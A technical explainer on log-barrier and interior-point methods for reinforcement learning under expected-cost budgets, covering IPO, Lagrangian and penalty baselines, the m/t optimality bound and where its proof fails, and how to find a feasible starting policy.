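# Interior-point and log-barrier methods for policy optimization under cost constraints

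## Cost budgets in reinforcement learning and what a barrier does

Interior-point and log-barrier methods train a reinforcement learning agent under a limit on cost. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many tasks also carry a cost that the reward does not capture well, such as wear on a robot's joints or delay on a phone network. The designer sets a limit on that cost, and a barrier method adds a penalty to the agent's objective that grows without bound as the cost nears the limit. The technique comes from constrained optimization, where it dates from the 1960s. It is attractive for learning agents because the penalty takes effect before the agent has broken the limit. It may still not keep the agent within the limit throughout training, because the agent's cost can only be estimated from noisy samples.

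### The constrained problem

Time runs in steps. At step k the agent observes a state s_k, takes an action a_k, and receives a reward r_k and a cost c_k. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training means changing its weights. One run of the policy from start to finish is an episode. The reward return of a policy is the average, over all the episodes it could produce, of the total reward:

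J_R(π) = E_π[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected cost J_C(π) is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is then the problem

maximize J_R(π) over policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the definition for any number of costs, each with its own budget. The slack is the budget still unused, d − J_C(π). It is positive inside the limit and negative once the policy has broken it, and a policy with positive slack on every constraint is strictly feasible. Names vary from paper to paper. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, write "constraint margin" for the slack, and in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025)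 the same three authors call it the "cost budget", so it pays to check which quantity a formula means.

The budget limits the average cost over episodes, not the cost of any single episode or state. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, the paper that brought the log barrier to CMDPs, test their method on a simulated agent that gathers apples among bombs, with a limit of 0.1 on the expected number of bombs it picks up. An agent that picks up one bomb in every tenth episode meets that limit. Discounting weakens the constraint further, because with γ = 0.99 a cost at step 500 counts for less than one percent of the same cost at the start. *IPO* also allows an undiscounted average cost per step, which removes this effect. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, compare the CMDP constraint with a hard constraint, which must hold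 at every step, and a chance constraint, under which the whole trajectory must stay safe with at least some stated probability. They rank the expected-cost constraint as weaker than the hard one, so a report that an agent "satisfied its safety constraint" may mean only that its expected cost stayed within the budget.

### Judging a new policy by the old one's data

The methods here all build on policy gradients. A policy gradient method runs the current policy, records what happened, and adjusts the network's weights to make actions that turned out well more probable. It judges an action by its advantage A(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, minus the expected return from following the policy from s onwards. A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average in that state. The gradient estimate is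 the average, over the recorded steps, of the advantage times the gradient of log π(a|s). Costs have their own advantage, A_C, and a positive value means the action is expected to incur more cost than the policy's average.

A single small step per batch of data wastes most of the data, yet many steps on the same batch can wreck the policy, because the recorded episodes describe a policy that the agent no longer follows. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, handles this with a clip. Let ρ be the probability of a recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

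min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

with ε typically 0.2. Once the new policy makes a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before, a further increase earns nothing, while changes that make the objective worse still count in full. The clip matters a good deal. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clip or penalty at all.

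A budget makes this reliance on old data more delicate. The algorithm has to judge the cost of a candidate policy before it runs that policy, since by running it the agent would already incur the cost. All it has are episodes from the old policy. There is an exact formula for the difference: the new policy's expected cost equals the old one's plus 1/(1 − γ) times the average of A_C over the states and actions of the new policy. The new policy's action probabilities are easy to compute. The states it would visit are unknown. Achiam and colleagues therefore keep the new action probabilities and substitute the states that the old policy visited:

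J_C(new) ≈ J_C(old) + 1/(1 − γ) × E_old[ ρ A_C(s, a) ]

This surrogate is accurate to first order for policies close to the old one, and its error has a proven bound that grows as the two policies move apart. An algorithm that relies on the surrogate to estimate the next policy's slack must therefore keep that policy close to the current one.

### Multipliers, penalties and barriers

Most ways of enforcing the budget in effect subtract a multiple of the cost gradient from the reward gradient, and they differ in how they set the multiple. A designer could fix it by hand, but designers know the limit and usually don't know how much reward a unit of cost should offset.

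The Lagrangian method learns the exchange rate between reward and cost. The agent maximizes J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), and after each round of training the algorithm changes the multiplier λ in proportion to J_C(π) − d, never letting it fall below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) usefully presents λ as a learned price of constraint violation. λ rises for as long as the cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and the cost keeps falling well below it. λ then declines until the cost comes back up to the limit, and because λ is now at its lowest, the agent overshoots again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified this quarter-cycle lag as typical of a badly tuned integral controller, a feedback rule that responds only to accumulated error. In one of their simulated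 tasks, with a cost limit of 200, cost and multiplier swung up and down throughout training. They added two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current violation and one that follows its trend, and the swings died down.

Even after their fix, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) applies a more elaborate controller to the same oscillation, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats instability as a recognized problem even with one scalar multiplier. Stooke and colleagues give a more basic reason to expect violations during training. The proofs that Lagrangian training converges assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, so training can produce many over-budget policies before λ rises enough to correct them.

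An exterior penalty needs no learned Lagrange multiplier. In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) subtract κ × max{0, J_C(π) − d} from the objective, with a constant κ. Inside the limit d, the term is zero and the agent trains as if there were no constraint. Beyond the limit, the full weight κ applies at once. They prove that if κ is finite but at least as large as the ideal Lagrange multiplier, the penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. However, κ needs some tuning, because too large a value magnifies the error from using old data. The algorithm applies the penalty to a surrogate estimate of the candidate policy's cost, so the penalty switches on when an update is predicted to exceed the limit, a little before an actual violation. But the penalty doesn't slow the agent as it approaches the limit,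 so the agent can reach it with no slack left to absorb errors in the prediction.

A barrier acts while the cost is still within the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, call the Lagrangian approach a remedy after the violation and the barrier a preemptive penalty. Their diagram is slightly unfair in drawing the Lagrangian term as zero everywhere inside the limit, since a λ left high by an earlier violation keeps pushing the cost down for a while after the policy is safe again. Their main point still holds, because the multiplier rises only when the cost is over the limit, whereas the barrier's push rises as the cost approaches it.

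To see where the logarithm comes from, start with the ideal penalty. It would be a wall: zero for every policy within the budget, infinite for every policy beyond it. A wall gives a gradient method nothing to follow, because it is flat on one side and infinite on the other. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, the standard textbook, replace it with the smooth function −log(slack)/t, where the barrier strength t is a positive number that the designer chooses. As the slack shrinks to zero, this function goes to infinity whatever the value of t. As t grows, the function flattens towards zero everywhere else, and so comes closer to the wall. An agent that maximizes reward adds the same quantity with the opposite sign:

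maximize J_R(π) + (1/t) log( d − J_C(π) )

The gradient of the log term is the cost gradient times −1/(t × slack). This factor is the effective penalty weight, and it replaces λ or κ. The table gives the penalty and the weight for the two values of t that Liu and colleagues plot.

| Slack | Penalty, t = 20 | Weight, t = 20 | Penalty, t = 50 | Weight, t = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 |
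| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 5 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 50 | 0.14 | 20 |

The penalty stays small even with a thousandth of a unit of slack left, and becomes infinite only at the limit. The barrier keeps the policy within the limit mainly through its slope, because the weight on cost rises tenfold each time the slack falls by a factor of ten. Boyd and Vandenberghe compare this to a particle that the objective pulls towards the optimum while each constraint repels it with a force inversely proportional to its distance. The particle comes to rest where the forces balance, always short of the limit, and a larger t moves the resting point closer to the limit.

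In the table, the slope at any fixed slack is gentler for t = 50 than for t = 20, although *CSPO* (2026), in its short restatement of the method, describes steeper gradients near the limit as a drawback of a larger t. A larger t does make the change in slope more abrupt. The weight stays close to zero until the slack is tiny and then climbs over a very short distance, which a training step of ordinary size can pass straight through.

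The barrier is also undefined for a policy that is already over budget, because it would require the logarithm of a negative number. Zhang and colleagues criticize the approach for this and for the numerical problems that an unbounded penalty can cause; their own penalty works from any starting policy. Stooke and colleagues raise a similar objection, citing random initial policies and noisy cost estimates. These objections are fair, and much of the later work on barriers responds to them.

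### Safe while learning, or safe at the end

How much this matters depends on when the budget has to hold. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic and colleagues distinguish two aims that the literature often conflates. Safe exploration requires every policy the agent runs during training to satisfy the constraints, while safe convergence requires this only of the final policy. Achiam and colleagues motivate safe exploration with a robot arm that learns an assembly task in a working factory, where a bad intermediate policy could damage the plant or hurt someone. For an agent that trains in a simulator, violations during training do no harm, and Milosevic and colleagues place language model fine-tuning in the same category.

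An oscillating Lagrangian run can be acceptable for safe convergence if training stops when the cost is under the limit. It fails at safe exploration almost by definition, because its cost goes over the limit during training. A barrier is better suited to safe exploration because its objective is defined only for policies with positive slack. Milosevic and colleagues argue that staying inside the feasible set also helps with the final policy, because with neural networks the set's boundary is curved, and an agent that reaches it early may settle on a poor policy there. Even under safe exploration, the guarantee covers only the expected cost of each policy, so single episodes can still exceed the limit.

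### Other things called barriers

Control engineers use "barrier" for something stricter. A control barrier function is a function h of the system's state, which in Kushwaha and Biron's convention is zero or negative on the safe states and positive elsewhere. In their running example, a cart balancing a pole must stay within a distance p_max of the centre of its track, so h = p² − p_max² for a cart at position p. The controller must choose actions for which h(next state) ≤ (1 − η) h(current state), with η between 0 and 1. If h is −1 and η is 0.1, the next value can be at most −0.9, so the cart can use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in one step and never leaves the safe set. A common implementation is a filter that replaces the policy's proposed action with the nearest one that meets this condition. Unlike a CMDP budget, this protects individual states, but it requires a model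 of how the system moves or a good approximation to one.

*A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zeng and Zhang, 2018) also uses a log barrier, but to limit how far the policy moves in one update. It does not limit the agent's cost. The algorithm, PPO-B, adds μ log(δ − D) to the PPO objective, where D is the squared difference between the square roots of an action's new and old probabilities, with μ = 1 and δ = 0.5. PPO-B beat PPO on 34 of 49 Atari games by average reward over the last 100 episodes.

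## Writing the barrier objective and setting its strength

Interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which Liu and colleagues presented at AAAI in 2020, adds one logarithmic term to PPO's objective for each cost budget. The algorithm takes seven lines of pseudocode and introduces one hyperparameter, the barrier strength t, which largely determines how much of its budget the agent leaves unused.

### One round of IPO

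The designer supplies a policy network, PPO's clip range ε and a value for t. In each round the agent runs its current policy for N episodes and records the observations, actions, rewards and costs. From these records the algorithm estimates the advantage of each recorded action and the expected cost of the policy. It then forms the objective

L_IPO = L_CLIP + (1/t) × [ log(d_1 − J_C1) + … + log(d_m − J_Cm) ]

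where L_CLIP is PPO's clipped objective, m is the number of budgets, and each logarithm contains the slack on one of them. An ordinary gradient optimizer such as Adam takes steps that increase L_IPO, and the next round starts from the new policy. An extra constraint needs only an extra logarithm. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage over CPO, the method from Achiam and colleagues' paper, in which every update solves a small constrained problem of its own.

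The pseudocode doesn't specify how to estimate the effect of a change in the network on J_C. Achiam and colleagues' surrogate provides this estimate. At the old policy, the cost gradient is the average of the cost advantage times the gradient of log π, divided by 1 − γ.

The code in OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, is a good guide to what this amounts to in practice. It never computes a logarithm. After each batch it takes the logged average cost per episode, computes the single number

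w = κ / (limit − cost),

where κ does the job of 1/t, and replaces the advantage A of every recorded action by (A − w A_C) / (1 + w). PPO then runs as usual. Dropping the logarithm is legitimate because a gradient method only ever uses its derivative. Dividing by 1 + w keeps a large w from inflating the size of the update, and Stooke and colleagues rescale their Lagrangian objective in the same way.

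The code departs from the formula in two places. It computes w once per batch, so the penalty does not increase if the policy drifts towards the limit during the gradient steps on that batch. It also caps w, and sets w to the cap whenever the cost is over the limit. Otherwise the negative slack would make w negative and reward the agent for incurring more cost. Policies that begin over the limit need more than this cap, and the next section covers them.

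### The penalty weight next to a Lagrange multiplier

IPO follows the gradient ∇L_CLIP − w ∇J_C, where w = 1/(t × slack) is the effective penalty weight. A Lagrangian method follows the same gradient with its multiplier λ in place of w. For a fixed t, w depends only on the current slack, whereas λ depends on the whole history of violations.

A very small problem shows the difference. An agent makes one decision. A safe action pays nothing and costs nothing, and a risky action pays 1 and costs 1. The policy is a single number x, the probability of the risky action, so the expected reward is x and the expected cost is also x. The budget is 0.2. The best policy is obviously x = 0.2. The barrier objective is

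x + (1/t) log(0.2 − x),

and its derivative is 1 − 1/(t(0.2 − x)), which is 1 − w. The agent raises x while w is below 1 and lowers it while w is above 1. It comes to rest where the slack equals 1/t, at

x = 0.2 − 1/t.

With t = 5 that gives x = 0, so the agent never takes the risky action. With t = 20 and t = 100, x is 0.15 and 0.19. The table shows w for several policies, and each column passes through 1 at the resting point.

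| x | Slack | w, t = 5 | w, t = 20 | w, t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.19 | 0.01 | 20 | 5 | 1 |

A Lagrangian agent that starts the same problem at x = 0 and λ = 0 oscillates. Its x passes 0.2 and keeps rising until λ reaches 1, and with small steps the pair then circles the solution (x = 0.2, λ = 1) without settling on it. The barrier agent climbs to 0.2 − 1/t and stops there, provided its steps are small and its slack is measured exactly.

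At that stopping point w equals 1 for any t, and 1 is also the ideal Lagrange multiplier, since raising the budget by one unit would raise the reward by one unit. This agreement is a special case of a general relation between barrier solutions and exact ones. At the exact solution of a constrained problem, the multiplier times the slack is zero, so at least one of them must be zero. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that a barrier solution satisfies the same conditions except that this product equals 1/t. The barrier therefore solves the original problem with one condition slightly loosened, by an amount that t controls.

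### The m/t bound

Liu and colleagues' one theorem shows that if the IPO optimum is strictly feasible, its L_CLIP value is at most m/t below the best value achievable within the budgets. In the risky-action problem, m is 1 and the loss is exactly 1/t, so the bound is tight.

The proof is the standard one for barrier methods. It has four steps.

1. Let θ_t be the network weights that maximize L_IPO. The gradient is zero there, so ∇L_CLIP equals the sum of w_i ∇J_Ci, where w_i = 1/(t × slack_i).
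2. Set the Lagrange multipliers to λ_i = w_i and form the Lagrangian, L_CLIP minus the sum of λ_i (J_Ci − d_i). Its gradient at θ_t is zero as well, by step 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that θ_t maximizes the Lagrangian.
3. At θ_t each constraint adds w_i × slack_i = 1/t to the Lagrangian, so its value there is L_CLIP(θ_t) + m/t.
4. For any policy within the budgets, every term λ_i (J_Ci − d_i) is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as L_CLIP. The best L_CLIP within the budgets is therefore no more than the Lagrangian's maximum, which is L_CLIP(θ_t) + m/t.

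### Where the proof fails

Step 2 does not follow. A zero gradient guarantees a global maximum only if the function is concave. Otherwise it may mark a local maximum, a saddle point or a minimum. The chapter *Interior-point methods* in Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook gives the same proof, but it assumes at the outset that the objective and all the constraints are convex, which is the corresponding condition for minimization. Liu and colleagues use the same steps without this assumption, which does not hold for reward and cost as functions of a neural network's weights.

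A small change to the example breaks the bound. The agent now decides twice, the risky action costs 0.5 each time, and the agent earns 1 only if it takes the risky action both times. The network cannot tell the two decisions apart, so it takes the risky action with the same probability x at each. The expected cost is still x, but the expected reward is x², so the best such policy within the budget of 0.2 has an expected reward of 0.04.

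With t = 100, the barrier objective x² + log(0.2 − x)/100 is highest at about x = 0.171, where the reward is about 0.0291. The shortfall is 0.0109, while the theorem allows 0.01. The excess is small, but better optimization would not remove it, because this point is the barrier objective's global optimum. The bound fails because of step 2. At x = 0.171 the weight w is about 0.341, and the Lagrangian x² − 0.341 (x − 0.2) is an upward-opening parabola with its lowest point at x = 0.171. With t = 40, the barrier objective decreases from x = 0 to the limit, so the optimum is never to take the risky action, and the agent loses 0.04 where the bound allows 0.025.

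An agent that learns by small steps does worse. The slope of the barrier objective at x = 0 is −5/t, which is negative for every t, so an agent that starts out very cautious stays at x = 0.

A separate weakness is that the bound is stated in terms of L_CLIP, an average of clipped advantages over the last batch of data, rather than the policy's return. By the surrogate formula, a difference in average advantage per step corresponds to a difference in return 1/(1 − γ) times as large, or 100 times for γ = 0.99. The theorem also compares the new policy only with policies that can be evaluated on the same batch, so it covers a single round rather than the whole of training. Within a round, it is better justified than the use of a neural network suggests. The clipped objective is concave in the action probabilities, so step 2 would hold for a policy stored as a table of probabilities, with the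 surrogate as its cost estimate. Liu and colleagues list thorough theoretical guarantees as future work.

### Where it holds: state-action frequencies

The argument does work for the true return if the unknown is something other than the network weights. For each state s and action a, let f(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking a in s:

f(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ P(s_0 = s, a_0 = a) + γ P(s_1 = s, a_1 = a) + γ² P(s_2 = s, a_2 = a) + … ]

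Researchers call f the occupancy measure. The expected reward is the sum of f(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost is the same expression with c in place of r. Both are linear in f. A valid f must also satisfy linear equations that match the time spent in each state to the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from elsewhere. As Milosevic and colleagues explain, a CMDP with finitely many states and actions is therefore a linear program. Dividing f(s, a) by the sum of f over all actions in s gives the policy's probability of a in s.

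Over f the barrier objective is a linear function plus the logarithm of a linear function, which is concave. The m/t bound then takes three lines. Let f_t maximize the barrier objective with one constraint, and let f be any other possible table within the budget. Moving a short way from f_t towards f cannot raise the objective, so

[J_R(f) − J_R(f_t)] − w [J_C(f) − J_C(f_t)] ≤ 0.

Because both returns are linear, these are the full differences and no approximation enters. Since J_C(f) is at most d, the second bracket is at most the slack at f_t, and so

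J_R(f) − J_R(f_t) ≤ w × slack = 1/t.

With m constraints the same steps give m/t. This is a bound on the actual expected return, over every policy.

The two-decision problem fits this picture once the agent can see its earlier action. It can then take the risky action twice with probability 0.2 and not at all otherwise, which gives an expected cost of 0.2 and an expected reward of 0.2, five times what the blind network could earn. Mixing "always" and "never" makes the problem linear again, and the solution is again 0.2 − 1/t. The blind network failed because it could not represent those mixtures.

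How much of this survives for a real network depends on what the network can represent. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prove a version for policies with adjustable weights. In the notation used here, with B for the barrier objective built on the true return, their bound on the loss of return is

m/t + (√ε_bias / (1 − γ)) × (1 + w_1 + … + w_m) + (M/μ_F) × ‖∇B‖.

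The m/t term is the familiar part. ε_bias measures how poorly the network can follow the improvements that the advantages indicate. It is zero for a table of softmax probabilities, shrinks for richer policy classes, and is large for policies like the blind network above. The bound multiplies its square root by a sum of the effective penalty weights, so a limited network weakens the guarantee more when its policy is close to the cost limit. The last term is zero at a stationary point. Elsewhere it depends on μ_F, which measures how strongly changes in the network weights move the action probabilities (M is a constant for the smoothness of the policy).

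The bound requires μ_F to stay above zero. Ni and Kamgarpour show that softmax policies, including neural ones, violate this condition as they approach determinism, and they suggest restricting the weights to a bounded region to prevent it. This restriction matters because a policy that has learned its task well is often close to deterministic.

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* is a more recent attempt along the same lines.

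This 2026 paper also rewrites the problem in terms of occupancy measures, which makes it convex. It assumes that, from any setting of the weights, the network can move its occupancy measure a small distance straight towards the optimum, which the blind network could not do either.

### The central path and raising t in stages

Each value of t has its own barrier solution, and the central path is the curve these solutions trace as t grows. In the one-decision problem, it runs from x = 0 at t = 5 towards x = 0.2 without reaching it. Boyd and Vandenberghe's chapter, *Interior-point methods*, describes getting close by solving once with a very large t, but says this method is "rarely, if ever, used", because with a large t the objective bends so sharply near the limit that the problem is hard to solve unless the solver starts close to the solution.

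The barrier method that Fiacco and McCormick proposed in the 1960s follows the path instead. It solves the problem for a modest t, multiplies t by a factor μ, solves again from the previous solution, and stops when m/t is below the acceptable error. The chapter suggests choosing the first t so that m/t is about as large as the initial shortfall in reward. An agent that starts at x = 0 is 0.2 short of the best reward, so t = 5, and x = 0 is already the solution for that t. With μ = 10, the next solutions are x = 0.18 at t = 50, 0.198 at t = 500 and 0.1998 at t = 5,000.

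Boyd and Vandenberghe give 10 or 20 as typical values of μ, and in their example with 100 constraints and 50 variables the total work hardly depends on the choice once μ is 10 or more. A learning agent has reason to raise t more cautiously, because it learns its cost by incurring it, whereas the textbook solver can compute the constraint at a trial point and reject the point. Raising t by a factor μ immediately divides the penalty weight w by μ. An agent resting at x = 0.15 with t = 20 has w = 1, in balance with the reward. If t jumps to 100, w falls to 0.2 and the reward pulls the agent outwards almost unopposed. If t rises only to 22, w falls to 0.91 and the pull is slight.

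The chapter also notes that the central path matters only because it leads to the solution, so each stage need not be solved exactly. That is right for a solver, but in safe exploration the agent runs every intermediate policy, so each policy's distance from the cost limit matters in itself.

Some reinforcement learning methods do reduce the barrier parameter in stages. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) uses a barrier to protect an agent's long-run average reward while it improves a second criterion, and divides the barrier parameter by a factor such as 10 after each block of training. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the usual cycle of solving, reducing the parameter and solving again, then replaces each full solution with a single optimization step. IPO instead keeps t fixed throughout training.

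### How Liu and colleagues choose t, and what a fixed t costs

Liu and colleagues found that a larger t led to higher reward, higher cost and slower convergence on Point-Gather, a task with apples and bombs. Because reward and cost both rise with t, they choose it by binary search. They start from a large value N, train, and halve the range depending on whether the cost meets the limit, which takes at most about log N runs. In practice they set N to the largest discounted reward the task allows and need only a few runs. They keep the same t when they change the task's limit.

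In the exact theory, every value of t gives a policy within the budget, and t only determines how far within. Searching for a t that keeps the policy's cost within the budget makes sense only if some values produce agents that exceed it. In practice, t therefore also acts as a safety setting, and searching for it may mean training agents that go over the limit, which is harmless in a simulator but risky on a factory floor.

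The suggested starting value is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If the designer doubles every reward, the barrier has half as much weight relative to the reward, and t must be halved to leave the solution unchanged. A rule that sets t to the largest possible reward would double it instead. The textbook rule, which chooses t so that m/t matches the initial shortfall, correctly lowers it. The practical harm is probably small, because the starting value is only the first one tried in a search and many PPO implementations normalize the advantages, which weakens the dependence on reward scale.

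Near the solution, w is close to the ideal multiplier λ*, so a fixed t leaves an unused budget of about 1/(t λ*). In the example, λ* is 1. If the risky action had a reward of 3 and the same cost of 1, λ* would be 3, and the unused budget at t = 20 would fall from 0.05 to about 0.017. The loss of reward would be 0.05 in both cases.

The budget d does not appear in this formula, which matters because Liu and colleagues keep t the same when the budget changes. With t = 20 and λ* = 1, the unused 0.05 is a quarter of a budget of 0.2 but half of a budget of 0.1, so a fixed t leaves a larger share of a tighter budget unused.

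Milosevic and colleagues call this effect regularization bias and cite IPO as the practical example. Zhang and colleagues also object that the barrier's solution differs from the original problem's. To remedy this, Milosevic and colleagues build into the limit on each update a barrier that recedes as the policy approaches it.

### The experiments of 2020

Liu and colleagues tested IPO on four simulated tasks and averaged the results of each experiment over ten random seeds. Some tasks had a limit on the discounted total cost, and some had a limit on the average cost per step.

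| Task | The agent earns reward for | Cost comes from | Limit, discounted total | Limit, average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | collecting 2 apples | picking up any of 8 bombs | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Point-Circle | running counter-clockwise round a circle | leaving a safe region | 5 | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah-Safe | running | exceeding a speed of 1 | 50 | not tested |
| Mars-Rover | reaching the far corner in few steps | falling into a hole | not tested | 0.01 |

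*IPO: Interior-point Policy Optimization under Constraints* compares IPO with CPO and with primal-dual optimization (PDO), a Lagrangian method given the same clipped objective as IPO. Plain PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimization, the method that CPO extends) were the unconstrained baselines. On the three tasks that limited discounted cost, IPO ended with more reward and less cost than CPO, although CPO converged faster. PDO matched IPO on Point-Gather after a time-consuming grid search over its settings, but varied more during training. It did worst on Point-Circle, and on HalfCheetah-Safe it stayed within the limit but earned the least reward. CPO could not handle limits on average cost per step. Under those limits, IPO satisfied the constraint on all three tasks, while PDO sometimes converged to a policy that violated it.

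Further runs on Point-Gather added mines as a second kind of hazard with its own limit, and IPO met both limits in three settings. When random noise was added to the effects of the agent's actions, IPO still reached a satisfactory policy at a noise level of 0.5, the middle of the three levels tested.

These results made IPO a standard baseline, but they are averages over seeds on a handful of small tasks, reported by the method's designers, who tuned t for each task. Later comparisons are less favorable. In the benchmark in *CSPO*, IPO finished above the cost limit on eight of nine tasks.

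The experiment that shows most about how IPO behaves is one where the constraint hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues loosened the Point-Gather limit from 0.1 to 1 bomb per episode. A random untrained policy picks up about 0.8, so every method started within the limit. IPO earned about as much reward as unconstrained PPO, and CPO about as much as unconstrained TRPO. But CPO's bomb count rose to about 1 per episode, while IPO's fell to about 0.25.

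### Safer, or biased inward

CPO maximizes reward and ignores cost as long as the predicted cost stays under the limit, so its cost depends on how it collects apples. Liu and colleagues explain the difference by saying that CPO always tries to push its cost up to the limit, which is not quite right because nothing in its objective rewards cost. IPO's penalty weight is always positive. Even when cost is far below the limit, the small weight is enough to make the agent avoid a bomb if it can do so without losing an apple. IPO was the better agent on this task, with a quarter as many bombs, but it is less clear how much of that is due to the barrier, because the two methods also use different underlying optimizers and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

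The result does not carry over to tasks in which the limit binds. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if every policy with the highest unconstrained reward breaks the limit, then every optimal policy within the limit uses the whole budget. The proof again uses state-action frequencies. If an optimal policy left some budget unused, mixing its frequencies with a small enough share of those of the best unconstrained policy would raise the reward while keeping the cost within the limit, so the policy could not have been optimal. On Point-Gather, the best unconstrained policy was probably within the loosened limit, in which case the theorem does not apply. It does apply in the risky-action problem, where the barrier agent with t = 20 earns a quarter less reward than it could have.

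Fan and colleagues also estimate how much reward any given policy could gain by using its unused budget, or slack. To first order, using a fraction β of the slack gains β × slack × (g_r · g_c)/‖g_c‖², where g_r and g_c are the gradients of reward and cost. Leaving slack unused therefore gives up reward only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent's caution lowers its reward, which it did not in the bombs example.

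Their own algorithm takes the opposite approach to IPO and raises the cost whenever it is below the limit. On a navigation task from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, it earned the most reward and tracked the limit most closely, while two competing methods, neither of them IPO, stayed well below the limit. This is only one task, and their convergence proof assumes exact gradients. An agent that aims directly at the limit also has no safety margin when its cost estimate is wrong.

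The best argument for the barrier's bias is that the unused budget can absorb errors, and a learning agent makes many of them. But a barrier with fixed t sets this margin badly. The margin is about 1/(t λ*), so it is thinnest where λ* is large, which is where a little extra cost brings the most reward and the agent has the strongest incentive to overspend. The margin also doesn't depend on how noisy the cost estimate is. In the risky-action problem, a designer can get a margin of 0.05 by lowering the budget to 0.15 and using a large t. This gives about the same policy as t = 20, and the margin stays at 0.05 if the rewards change.

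## Finding a starting policy within the budget

A log barrier needs a starting policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and a newly initialized network often doesn't meet this requirement. The logarithm is undefined when the slack, the limit minus the policy's cost, is zero or negative. If code takes the logarithm of a negative slack, it gets NaN ("not a number"), which the next gradient step can spread to the network's weights.

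The failure is harder to notice in code that uses only the derivative. In the risky-action problem with a budget of 0.2 and t = 20, an untrained policy that takes the risky action half the time has a slack of −0.3, so w = 1/(20 × −0.3) = −0.17. The slope of the objective is 1 − w = 1.17, so the agent moves towards more risk slightly faster than it would with no constraint. The barrier still pushes the agent away from the limit, but the agent is already past it, so the push takes it further over budget. This effect is much stronger just past the limit. At x = 0.21, the weight is −5 and the slope is 6.

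Most methods for CMDPs assume strict feasibility in some form, but a barrier needs more than the others. The Lagrangian method in *CSPO* assumes that a policy with positive slack exists, and nobody has to know which one it is. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the policy itself. Their algorithm, LB-SGD, follows noisy gradients of the barrier objective with steps short enough to keep every policy feasible. It needs a known starting point θ_0 at which

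J_Ci(θ_0) − d_i ≤ −β for every constraint i, with β > 0.

The starting policy must have a slack of at least β under every cost limit, or it might itself be unsafe. A second assumption covers a band along the limits that is at most β/2 wide. At each point in that band, some single direction must lower all the costs that are near their limits, so that the agent can back away from several limits at once.

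### How IPO started outside its limit

A random Point-Gather policy picks up about 0.8 bombs. The limit in the main experiment of Liu and colleagues was 0.1, so IPO started with a slack of about −0.7. The runs with two kinds of hazard probably also started well over their limits. One had three bombs with a limit of 0.04 and five mines with a limit of 0.06. If pickups scale with the number of hazards, a random policy would collect about 0.3 bombs and 0.5 mines, again roughly eight times the limits.

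Liu and colleagues write that a policy that breaks a constraint has to satisfy it first, but the published pseudocode for IPO has no step that does this. With a cost limit of 0.1 and a starting policy whose cost is 0.8, the objective for the first update contains log(0.1 − 0.8), which is undefined. IPO met the limit by the end of training, so their code must have dealt with the problem somehow.

One way to bring a policy within the budget is to cap w at a value W, as OmniSafe does. IPO then acts as an exterior penalty with κ = W until the policy is back within the limit. This works only if W exceeds the reward gained per unit of cost. If the risky action earns a reward of 3 per unit of cost and W is 1, the slope outside the limit is 3 − 1 = 2, and the agent ends up taking the risky action every time.

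### A cautious controller that already works

The easiest way to start is with a controller that somebody already trusts. Usmanova and colleagues give the examples of an engineer who tunes a machine without exceeding its temperature limit and a robot that improves a pretrained policy in a new environment. The designer records the controller's states and actions, trains the network to reproduce the actions, runs the network for a number of episodes, and switches on the barrier if the measured slack is comfortably positive. The next section discusses how many episodes this takes. Where cost comes only from acting, as with the bombs, a policy that does almost nothing will also work, but it won't work where inaction is costly, as with delay on a phone network.

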